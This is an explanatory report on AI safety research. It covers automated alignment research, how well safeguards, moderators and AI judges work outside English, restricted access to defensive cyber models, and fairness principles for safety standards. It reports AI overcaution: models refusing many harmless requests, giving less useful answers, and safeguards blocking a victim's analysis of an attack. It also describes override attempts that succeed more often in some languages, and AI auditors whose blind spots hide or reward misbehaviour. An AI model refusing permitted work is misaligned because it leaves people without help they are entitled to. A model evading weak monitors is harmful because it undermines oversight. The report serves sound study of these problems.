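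Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days. The August agents could make 150 attempts because each took about half an hour of training. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need three months to make the same number. Capability research may get feedback sooner, so safety research could fall behind even if the agents were equally good at both.

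Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents for fuzzy tasks on similar work that people can check. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that this would make it good at designing new ones. But nobody can measure whether the skill has transferred without already being able to judge the new designs. Also, if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing.

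Scalable oversight could help people make those judgements by breaking a hard question into easier ones, as debate does. But some of the smaller questions will still lack clear answers, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected. Debate works best when a claim follows from a series of steps and people can reject it if one step fails, but a safety assessment has to combine many probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption.

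Reviewers could have much less to read and combine if agents condensed the research. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent periodically produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work. A separate agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the condensed version, and the accuracy of its predictions would measure how good that version is. But a condensed version that reproduces the original conclusions will also reproduce any mistake they share.

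Another possibility is to measure how much reviewers miss. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers AI work with undisclosed flaws to see whether they notice. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another use AI to help find them. A low detection rate would be a strong reason not to delegate, but a high one would be weaker evidence in favour, since the test would include only errors that somebody knew how to make.

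Resolution, a nonprofit whose staff include former members of UK AISI's alignment team, is betting partly on theory. Before anyone uses a training method on a superintelligence, it hopes to find mathematical reasons to expect the method to work. It also hopes to use theory to decide which automated research deserves attention. People can check a proof without trusting its author, but the conclusion holds only if the assumptions do, and judging whether they describe a real AI system is another fuzzy task. Resolution accepts that all its bets could fail. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the money is also meant to pay for finding evidence of why alignment is hard, which could at least give developers a concrete reason to delay handing the research over to AI.

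## Whom do AI safeguards protect less well?

AI safeguards often work less well in languages other than English, especially languages with little text online. The gap varies widely between models, and a few recent ones have almost none. Some AI content moderation systems, however, nearly stop working when the language changes. Evidence about dialects and social groups is more limited, but it also suggests unequal protection.

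When a safeguard fails in Swahili, the people harmed may or may not be Swahili speakers. If a chatbot explains in Swahili how to commit fraud, the victims could live anywhere. But if it gives a suicidal user dangerous advice, or refuses to answer a harmless medical question, the user is harmed. Most studies count harmful answers without separating these cases, so they are better evidence of how evenly a safeguard works across languages than of how the resulting harm is distributed.

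### Harmful answers outside English

Researchers know much more about AI safety in English than in any other language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 papers and found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites another count, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English.

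To help fill this gap, safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

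On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within roughly 10–15% of English. The models did worst on attempts to override instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training data. The models also did worse on privacy in English than in other languages, with English trailing the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

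These results come from a single run per language on models that are now old, and few reviewers assessed the answers. Some of the bad answers were nonsense. For example, one model was asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's father, and it produced a rambling, partly English text about a film star. Such an answer may do little damage, but Telugu speakers still get a worse product.

The gap can be much wider in languages that developers rarely test. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark, found that refusal rates for harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages.

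Newer models differ greatly from one another. For *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) created versions of 200 harmful English requests in 60 languages and used an AI judge to count the unsafe answers. They also tested harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones. The table gives some of their results, with the last two columns averaged across languages.

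| Model | Harmful answers to the English originals | Harmful answers to translated versions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

A developer that tested Olmo only on the English originals would have found nothing wrong. Llama, by contrast, was least safe in English. The translations also changed some of the wording, so language may not explain the whole difference for either model, but a good score in English is weak evidence that a model is safe in other languages.

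Translating an English test can also miss failures that appear only with local details. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic details with local groups, institutions and events, most models gave fewer harmful answers, but they often failed on different requests. About 45% of the failures that appeared with only one kind of detail appeared only with the local kind.

The models tested in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) apparently had the information they needed to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages, but often didn't refuse. They still answered harmless requests in these languages, and researchers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by looking at the models' internal computations. These results suggest that the failures to refuse don't come from a failure to understand the languages.

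This suggests that better training could close much of the gap, and Neuwinger and colleagues found that it can. After training on their multilingual data, a small Apertus model's rate of harmful answers fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and its rate of wrongful refusals fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. A small Olmo model's rate of harmful answers fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its rate of wrongful refusals rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Both models also got worse at mathematics. Safety improved nearly as much in languages left out of the training as in those included, so developers may not need a large safety dataset for every language.

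The leading commercial models may already do better. Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model found minimal differences in refusals of harmful requests across seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. But all seven have many millions of speakers, and the tests don't show how the model responds in Yoruba or Telugu.

### Safe answers that are less useful

A model can keep its rate of harmful answers low by refusing too much. GPT-OSS was among the safest models in the table, yet it refused almost a third of the harmless requests. That figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. But the other models refused far fewer of the same requests.

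*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measures how often safety training makes a model's answers less helpful in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The researchers gave four open models 1,800 requests that sounded sensitive but were safe. An AI judge compared each model's answer with that of a version whose safeguards they had disabled. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of comparisons in which the judge found the version without safeguards more helpful.

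This loss of helpfulness was greater outside English for most of the models and languages. Compared with English speakers, users of many languages lost more helpfulness and also got weaker protection from harmful answers. In most models, Chinese speakers got about as much protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness.

Qwen3 was an exception, because its safety cost was highest in English, at 57.4%, and lower in the other languages, such as 45.0% in Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower costs to safeguards that often failed to engage outside English. A low safety cost can therefore mean either that a safeguard is well designed or that it isn't working.

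Refusals explain only part of the loss. On two of the three sets of requests, the versions with and without safeguards refused about equally often, but the version with safeguards tended to give less complete and less practical answers. A test that counts only refusals would miss this problem in, for example, an AI shop assistant that gives vague advice in Vietnamese.

The study's AI judge may be a weakness. It agreed fairly well with human reviewers in English, Korean and Chinese, but each of those languages had only one reviewer, and Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese had none.

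### Do AI judges agree across languages?

Researchers often use AI judges to measure these gaps, so a judge that is less accurate in some languages can hide a gap or create a false one. In the joint government test, the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. They disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

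The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it. Mistakes like this make a model look safer than it is, and here they would have done so more in Japanese than in English. Vij and colleagues gave the human verdict priority, so the judge's leniency didn't affect their main results, but a developer that used the judge alone would have had no such correction.

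Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently LLM judges give the same verdict on the same material in different languages. Like the CAPA measure of similarity between models, kappa is 0 when verdicts agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), five judges averaged a kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages. Agreement was lower in low-resource languages, even for judges trained for multilingual use.

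A kappa of 0.3 is a warning sign, but it could reflect anything from occasional to frequent changes of verdict, depending on the share of transcripts that pass. If an auditor passes half of the shop's transcripts, a kappa of 0.3 means that two language versions of the same transcript get the same verdict 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the auditor passes 95% of them, the same kappa means 93% agreement. This matters for Fu and Liu's result because they gave the judges correct answers, so a good judge should have passed nearly all of them.

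A judge can give consistent verdicts across languages and still be wrong. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested a judge on six sets of questions. Its kappa, a measure of agreement, was highest (0.55) on a set where only 56% of its verdicts were correct, and was only 0.24 on the set where it was most accurate (74%). Taking a vote across languages raised accuracy by about one percentage point on four sets but lowered it by about 10 and 17 points on the other two.

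Comparing two answers seems easier for a judge than scoring one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of Indian languages in which the average kappa between people and AI was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for single scores. Agreement on single scores was particularly low for Bengali and Odia. But an overseer usually has to decide whether one action is safe, which is closer to scoring a single answer than to comparing two.

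### Moderators, dialects and groups

Moderation systems, which flag harmful text before or after a chatbot responds, can fail almost completely when the language changes. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of these systems on 1,341 examples from Singapore. Each example appeared in Singlish (a creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil), Chinese, Malay and Tamil, with roughly the same content in each language.

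Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, report that the open moderator WildGuard scored 78.89% on Singlish but 2.32% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese, which has far more text online than Tamil. These are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are right:

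F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

WildGuard caught only about 1% of the unsafe Tamil examples, unless nearly all of its Tamil flags were wrong. The Singlish score is less impressive than it looks, because about 77% of the examples are unsafe and a moderator that flagged everything would score about 87%. WildGuard's own benchmark covers only English, so its failure in Tamil is a reason not to use it for Tamil, but it does not prove that a Tamil moderator cannot be built.

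Good data can partly make up for a language's lack of resources. In a contest covering four languages, the best system for Bodo, the language with the fewest resources, scored 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best English system. Human labellers agreed much more often on the Bodo examples, which were also easier.

Moderators can also block harmless requests. Some filters block text that a model rates as statistically unusual, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless requests in Bengali, a language with about 230 million native speakers, and 97.9% of harmless requests that mixed languages. Many people mix languages in everyday conversation, so these filters would treat their normal speech as an attack.

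Safety can also vary between dialects of the same language. In Indonesia, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave harmful answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese. Most safety tests would miss this, since 18 of the 27 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed made no allowance for dialects or mixed languages. Only five systematically measured wrongful refusals. These counts are approximate because a second reviewer gave exactly the same score only about half the time.

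Some evidence also suggests that safeguards treat groups unequally. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which models were asked to rewrite hateful text without the hate and wrongly refused harmless requests connected with particular nationalities, religions or minority identities. The safeguard therefore hindered people trying to clean up abuse. A comparison of languages wouldn't reveal this kind of failure, since everyone involved might be writing in English.

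### One overseer, the same gap everywhere

An AI overseer that protects some people less well does more damage than a human reviewer with the same flaw, because many organisations can use the same overseer. If ten shops each employ a person to review their AI agents, one reviewer may read Tamil well and another may know Hausa. But if all ten buy the same AI auditor and it reads Tamil poorly, all ten have the same weakness. Roberts and Ziosi make a similar point in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* about foundation models, the general models on which companies build their own products. A bias in the foundation model can reappear in every product that uses it.

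The auditor's reports can also hide the gap. Suppose the shop's agent misbehaves in 2% of its English conversations and 4% of its Tamil ones, and the auditor catches 90% of the English cases but only 45% of the Tamil ones. Leaving false alarms aside, the auditor will report misbehaviour in 1.8% of conversations in both languages. The shop will conclude that it treats its customers equally, although Tamil speakers face twice the risk.

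An average would also hide the problem. If 5% of the bad conversations are in Tamil, the auditor's overall detection rate is nearly 88%, which would satisfy most buyers. Using the auditor to grade the agent during training could make the problem worse by rewarding bad behaviour in Tamil that it misses.

Developers can remedy this by checking the auditor against human labels separately in each language, just as they should for each model it grades. This requires reviewers who know the language, and developers often have none for the languages with the largest gaps.

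### Who gets AI for defence?

People can also lose protection because they aren't allowed to use the AI that would help them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July 2026 attack with US models, the models' safeguards hindered the work. Bomey and Sabin report that the company couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos because that model restricts how it responds to certain cybersecurity requests. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

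The safeguards exist because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A request to find a program's weak point could come from its owner or from a thief, and a model can't easily tell which. Releasing a model to everyone when it is much better at hacking than earlier ones could let attackers exploit flaws before defenders repair them. Anthropic gave a similar reason in April 2026 when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could use it to secure their software first.

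Giving a few organisations early access to an AI model can protect many others. If the maker of a popular web browser repairs a flaw, everybody who installs the update benefits. But that repair doesn't fix flaws in a hospital's own booking system or a small company's billing program. Attackers with a comparable model could target these systems while their owners are still waiting for access.

The Hugging Face case is awkward for supporters of the restrictions, because they blocked the victim of an attack that a US company's own agents had carried out. OpenAI later switched off similar filters for the three outside researchers it had invited to investigate, so exceptions were possible for people with the right relationship to the developer. The case also shows that restricting one model may only lead people to use another. If the alternative is just as capable, the restriction burdens honest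 users without doing much to stop attackers. If it is weaker, the restriction limits attackers but also leaves defenders with a weaker tool.

Developers can make safeguards less of a burden by blocking fewer tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic allowed its Claude Opus 5 model to look for flaws in source code at every level of access. The model still refuses to look for them in compiled programs, a task more common among attackers, who often don't have the source code. The change helps a shop that wrote its own billing program more than one that bought the program without the source code, and it wouldn't necessarily help someone analyse an attack already under way.

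The other way to decide who gets access is to check who users are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Checking identity lets defenders do more, but it favours organisations that can prove who they are and what they need. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may find that harder than a bank does. Nobody seems to have published figures on who applies for such access and who gets it, so we don't know how large this inequality is.

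### Safety for whom?

At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes the remark as a challenge to people who define AI safety mainly as preventing human extinction. Wang argues that their stated aim of protecting all of humanity leaves out the question "safety for whom?" and that talk of catastrophe or of a cold war with China serves particular commercial and political interests.

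Wang compares two US documents from before 2025. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety problem, while a California bill, SB 1047, focused on mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. For instance, a hiring program that rejects women would be a safety problem under the Blueprint but would fall far short of the harms the California bill focused on.

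The charge of neglect has some support. Oduro (2024), in *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*, points to draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on the misuse of powerful models. The draft dealt with national security and expressly left out bias and discrimination. It did cover sexual images made without consent, but Oduro argues that people can't understand or prevent this abuse if they treat it separately from violence against women.

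In the same month, however, NIST published another document that listed harmful bias among twelve risks of generative AI, though with less specific advice than an earlier draft. This suggests that institutions put discrimination in a separate and weaker category rather than forgetting about it.

A focus on catastrophe also can't explain most of the language gap. In the joint government test, safeguards against ordinary crime and attempts to override instructions were weaker outside English, and neither threat has much to do with extinction. A more likely cause is the dominance of English in training data and tests, which worrying less about catastrophe wouldn't change.

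The claim about interests is harder to test. Companies decide who gets their most powerful defensive tools first, and they can use warnings about danger to justify that control, but a warning can be true even if the company that issues it profits from it.

People who worry most about catastrophe can rightly argue that no risk is more universal than extinction, but smaller catastrophes don't affect everyone equally. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals would do most harm where the hospitals had the weakest defences, which could well be places without early access to defensive AI.

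A risk that everyone shares also isn't necessarily the most urgent. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would threaten every person equally, while a biased hiring program may be almost certain to deny some applicants a job. Extinction is vastly worse, so even a small chance of it could deserve more effort. But the comparison depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody can reliably measure.

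The two concerns overlap more than the dispute suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, treats language gaps as a problem for preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in 59 languages and 50% in a sixtieth. Its average refusal rate is still about 98%, but the weak language endangers everyone, including people who speak only English. Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to improve safeguards in Hausa or Telugu.

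Preventing catastrophic misuse meets only part of what Hausa and Telugu speakers need. A developer could make its model harder to misuse for building a weapon by having it refuse anything that sounds remotely dangerous in those languages. But the model might then also refuse to tell a parent which household chemicals are poisonous to a child.

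## What would a standard that protects everyone require?

A standard that protects everyone would limit the risk of harm for every group an AI system affects, including people who never use it. A limit on average risk can't do this, because a low risk for most people can offset a very high risk for a few. But protecting the worst-off group sometimes increases the total number of people harmed, and philosophers have long disagreed about when that is fair. The most defensible compromise is probably to guarantee every group a minimum level of protection by limiting its risk, then keep total harm as low as possible within that limit.

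### Four meanings of "universal"

People might call a safety standard universal because it binds every developer, applies in every country, protects every user, or protects every affected person. A standard can meet one of these descriptions but not another.

Suppose a law requires every developer of coding agents to pass the same test of 1,000 dangerous commands. If all the commands are in English, the law gives little protection to users who write in Tamil. If every country passed this law but exempted small companies, the online shop could still buy an untested agent from one of them.

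A standard that protects every user can still leave other people out. The shop's agent might handle customers' data safely in every language, yet tell a man his former partner's new address after the courier redirects his gift to her. The standard would not cover her because she has never used the agent. A developer could voluntarily protect everyone its system affects, including people who don't use it, but this would not bind other developers.

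Protecting every affected person is the goal, and the other kinds of universality are mostly ways of reaching it. For example, a standard needs to bind every developer because otherwise the harm may move to whichever supplier has the lowest standards.

### Average risk and worst-group risk

Suppose an AI system affects several groups. Call each group's share of the affected people *p* and its rate of harm *r*. The average risk is

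*p*₁ × *r*₁ + *p*₂ × *r*₂ + … + *p*ₙ × *r*ₙ

and the worst-group risk is simply the highest of the rates *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ.

If 95% of people face a 0.1% risk of harm from an AI system and the other 5% face a 2% risk, the average risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%. The system would meet a 0.2% limit on average risk, even though the smaller group's risk is ten times that limit. Among a million people, it would harm 950 in the larger group and 1,000 in the smaller one, so 5% of the people would suffer more than half of the harm.

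The average also depends on who uses the system. If the smaller group grows to 20% of users, the average rises to 0.48%, even though nobody's risk has changed. A limit on worst-group risk doesn't have this problem. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses the fact that no mixture of groups can have a higher average risk than its worst group. A system that keeps every group's risk below 0.2% therefore keeps the average below 0.2%, however the mix changes.

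*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI evaluations report average performance, which can hide rare but severe failures. Nuclear regulators require several layers of defence and an explicit analysis of what remains uncertain, rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome.

The two measures can favour different systems. Suppose a developer can choose between these two:

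| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm in the larger group (950,000 people) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rate of harm in the smaller group (50,000 people) | 2% | 0.2% |
| People harmed in the larger group | 950 | 1,900 |
| People harmed in the smaller group | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total harmed | 1,950 | 2,000 |

System A has the lower average risk, and System B has the lower worst-group risk.

### Which system is fairer?

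A utilitarian, who judges a choice by its total effect on people's wellbeing, would normally pick System A because it harms 50 fewer people. Choosing B would spare 900 people in the smaller group but harm 950 more in the larger one, and those 950 could fairly ask why harm to them should count for less. A utilitarian might still choose B if each harm did more damage in the smaller group, for instance if its members were poorer and a wrong charge left them unable to pay rent.

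John Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought they should follow a rule called maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. People who followed this rule without knowing which group they would belong to would choose System B.

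John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend utilitarianism. If you are equally likely to be anyone, your chance of being harmed is the average risk, so you should choose System A. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For instance, it would favour replacing System A with a system that harmed 1.9% of both groups. This would spare 50 people in the smaller group and harm 17,100 more in the larger one. In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that people would reject Rawls's rule of favouring the worst-off even if they couldn't assign probabilities to who they might be.

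Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. It makes sense mainly when the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome and the alternatives could lead to an intolerable one. A 2% risk of a wrong invoice is tolerable if the shop will refund it, so the argument for maximin is weak in that case. It is much stronger if the risk is of dangerous advice to a suicidal user. Rawls was also discussing a permanent choice about the whole structure of society, while people can revise a safety standard, though a small group with little influence may find it hard to get a bad one changed.

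Contractualists, such as T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. They compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of contractualism includes the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology but lives under a flight path. Debris from a plane kills him. Passengers take a similar risk in order to travel, but Jeb gets nothing from flying and nobody consulted him about the route.

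The woman whose address the shop's agent revealed is in much the same position. One reply to Jeb is that he benefits from living in a society where people can pursue their own aims, even if this exposes others to small risks. That may justify a tiny risk that is hard to avoid, but it hardly justifies one that the shop could cheaply remove. A contractualist might therefore object more to a 0.15% risk for people who gain nothing from a system than to a 0.2% risk for its customers. Ranking systems by worst-group risk would not capture this difference.

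Comparing objections one at a time also has an awkward result. Derek Parfit imagined a choice between giving one person 40 more years of life and giving that person and a million others five more years each. The first person has the most at stake, so they would get the 40 years, which Parfit thought was clearly wrong.

Contractualists also disagree about when to consider a person's objection. Before any accident, the small risk of dying in traffic may be worth the benefits of living in a city with cars. After a fatal accident, the victim would clearly have been better off without cars, but banning everything that might kill someone would rule out most useful activities. Suikkanen defends a version of contractualism that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. A safety standard can do something similar by limiting risks in advance and giving people a remedy if the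 system harms them anyway.

### What people choose behind the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested how people choose rules for an AI when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, and some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose a rule for an AI assistant, which would either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards.

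In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the disadvantaged than people who knew their field. In the two largest, their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If 50% of the people who knew their field had chosen to help, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that about 72% of the people behind the veil did.

Choices made behind the veil were also more likely to last. The researchers assigned each participant a new field and asked which rule they would pick for another round. In one study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now lose out under that rule. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the rule, compared with 30% of the others.

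Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains the choices better than fear of ending up in a bad field. Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often, and mentioning it predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. But they gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. Participants behind the veil also favoured the disadvantaged when they knew the other players were computer programs, to which they owed no fairness.

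The wording of the rules may matter too. When the researchers labelled the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their effects in charts, the veil had no significant effect, but this was also the smallest study. The main studies recruited only people living in the UK, and a bonus of at most £1.50 is very different from a serious harm.

Participants also had only two rules to choose from, which excluded any compromise. In an older experiment, reported in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), people in conditions resembling Rawls's veil could also choose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and this was overwhelmingly the most popular principle. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed rules for AI. Without those tests, their results support giving priority to the worst-off more clearly than they support maximin.

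### Fair principles without moral agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, who later worked on the veil experiments, argues that people can choose principles for AI without first agreeing on the true moral theory. Even someone who had found that theory couldn't expect to convince everyone through evidence and reason, so building it into powerful AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel recommends looking for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

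One way to find shared principles is to look for what people already agree on. Many religious and secular traditions support some protection from violence, for example, though they give different reasons for it. Gabriel therefore sees human rights as a promising basis for AI principles. Another way is to ask what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance, where they might insist that AI benefit the world's poorest people. A third is to let people discuss and vote on the principles, which could give the result a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't.

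Letting each country set its own standard wouldn't be enough to protect everyone. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, decent societies can still come into conflict over their different values, and AI may be as hard to divide along national borders as the internet.

Agreement on general words can also be misleading. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles, which found that they converged on values such as fairness and privacy but differed substantially on what those values mean and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of these documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

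Developers often train models on pooled human ratings, which creates a problem for AI overseers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that pooling can favour the majority view among the raters. Suppose 95 of 100 raters belong to a larger group and don't recognise a phrase as a threat, while the five from a smaller group do. A majority vote would label the phrase harmless, and an overseer trained on that label could learn to ignore such threats.

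### A common minimum with local additions

A common minimum would combine protection for each group with the utilitarian concern for total harm. Developers would reject any system that exposes a group to more than an agreed level of risk, *L*, then choose the one with the lowest average risk from those that remain:

minimise *p*₁ × *r*₁ + … + *p*ₙ × *r*ₙ, provided that no *r* is higher than *L*

With *L* at 0.2%, System A fails and System B passes. If another system harmed 0.12% of the larger group and 0.2% of the smaller one, the developer would have to prefer it to B, because it protects the smaller group equally well and harms fewer people overall. Under a rule based only on the harm rate in the worst-affected group, the two systems would rank equally.

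One objection to a single standard is that it imposes one culture's values on everyone else. In Roberts and Ziosi's interviews about international standards for fair AI, one interviewee said that using a standard based on a US rule of thumb for hiring would be illegal in the UK. The rule treats a hiring process as possibly discriminatory if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. Under this rule, a company that hires 50% of male applicants should hire at least 40% of female applicants.

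A common minimum avoids some of these conflicts by covering only the most widely recognised harms, such as violence or revealing someone's home address to a stalker. Countries and communities could add stricter rules. One country might require the shop's agent to delete customer records after a month, and another after a year. Roberts and Ziosi recommend a similar split for technical standards, with international bodies setting higher-level rules and more agile organisations writing the detailed specifications.

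However, an added rule can also harm people. A government might require the agent to report customers who buy banned religious books, and call this extra protection for the public. Local rules would therefore have to respect the minimum too. This imposes a value, because any standard that protects everyone must hold that a local majority may not withdraw basic protection from a minority.

The minimum would also be incomplete if it only prohibited harm, because a chatbot could meet it in Hausa by refusing every medical question. Gabriel notes that duties not to harm people have wider support than duties to provide them with goods and services. It may be easier to agree on a narrower duty, which would require companies to make a service work reasonably well for each group they offer it to.

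Rawls also objected that nothing in principles of this kind determines how high the minimum should be, so better-off people will keep trying to lower it, and worse-off people may gain nothing from later progress. People will certainly argue about *L*, but an explicit number at least gives them something definite to challenge. *L* should be much lower for severe or irreversible harms than for a wrong invoice, and a standard could require regular reviews to tighten it as systems improve.

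### How many groups?

People can divide a population into groups almost without end. Ten languages, five age bands, two sexes and two categories of disability make 200 groups. In the finest division, each person is a separate group with a rate of harm of either 0% or 100%, so the worst-group risk becomes 100% as soon as the system harms anyone.

Even before that point, chance makes some groups look worse than they are. Suppose all 200 groups have a true risk of 0.1% and the developer checks 1,000 conversations from each. There is about a 50% chance that at least one group will appear to have a risk of 0.5% or more, and the developer could waste a lot of effort trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

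A standard should therefore name the groups in advance and give a reason for each. The reason might be a history of discrimination or a known weakness, such as poor performance in low-resource languages. Complaints and incident reports could suggest further groups, but the developer would need to test on new data before concluding that these groups face a higher risk.

A standard that protects everyone would need to monitor more than one vulnerable group, because the worst-off group can change. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found that it kept changing between evaluations. With a separate threshold for each group, the group that most often came last did so in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if four groups had come last equally often. The study therefore reports how well the worst-off group did without identifying the group.

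### Measuring the risk to a small group

Small groups are harder to measure because they provide less data. If a developer finds no harm in *n* randomly chosen conversations, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 conversations if none of them involves harm, and about 2,400 if one does.

If the group accounts for 5% of conversations, the developer would have to sample about 30,000 conversations to get 1,500 from that group. It would be far cheaper to sample the group separately, or to have people who know its language write realistic tests. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes the weight a decision-maker gives to a group's errors from how much information is available about the group. A developer that lacks data about Tamil speakers should collect more rather than give less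 weight to their safety.

Developers won't be able to test for every group, because some languages have so few speakers that a developer can't find enough people to write and judge the tests. The standard should then record the risk as unknown, since counting missing evidence as a pass would give developers a reason not to look for problems. It should also require extra precautions, such as having a person approve the agent's riskier actions.

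### What protection costs other people

Lowering the worst-off group's risk can make a system worse for others. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that if a developer switches from the system with the lowest average risk to one with different group risks, at least one group's risk must rise. If none rose, at least one would have to fall, which would lower the average, so the original system couldn't have had the lowest one.

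The proof applies to a fixed set of possible systems, but developers can often add better ones to that set. For example, Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual training made one small model safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, though worse at mathematics. Such training data costs money, but paying for it doesn't have to make anyone less safe.

Making a system more cautious can also make it flag too much. *ReCIRC* (2026) presents a method for controlling how often a model's predictions go wrong in different groups. In a test on outlining polyps (abnormal growths) in medical images, the method reduced the worst-group risk compared with a standard method, but it marked an area about 45% larger on average. An AI overseer could similarly catch more misbehaviour in Tamil by flagging more conversations, including harmless ones. In another *ReCIRC* test, on recognising letters, the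 worst-group risk stayed well above the target with every method the researchers used.

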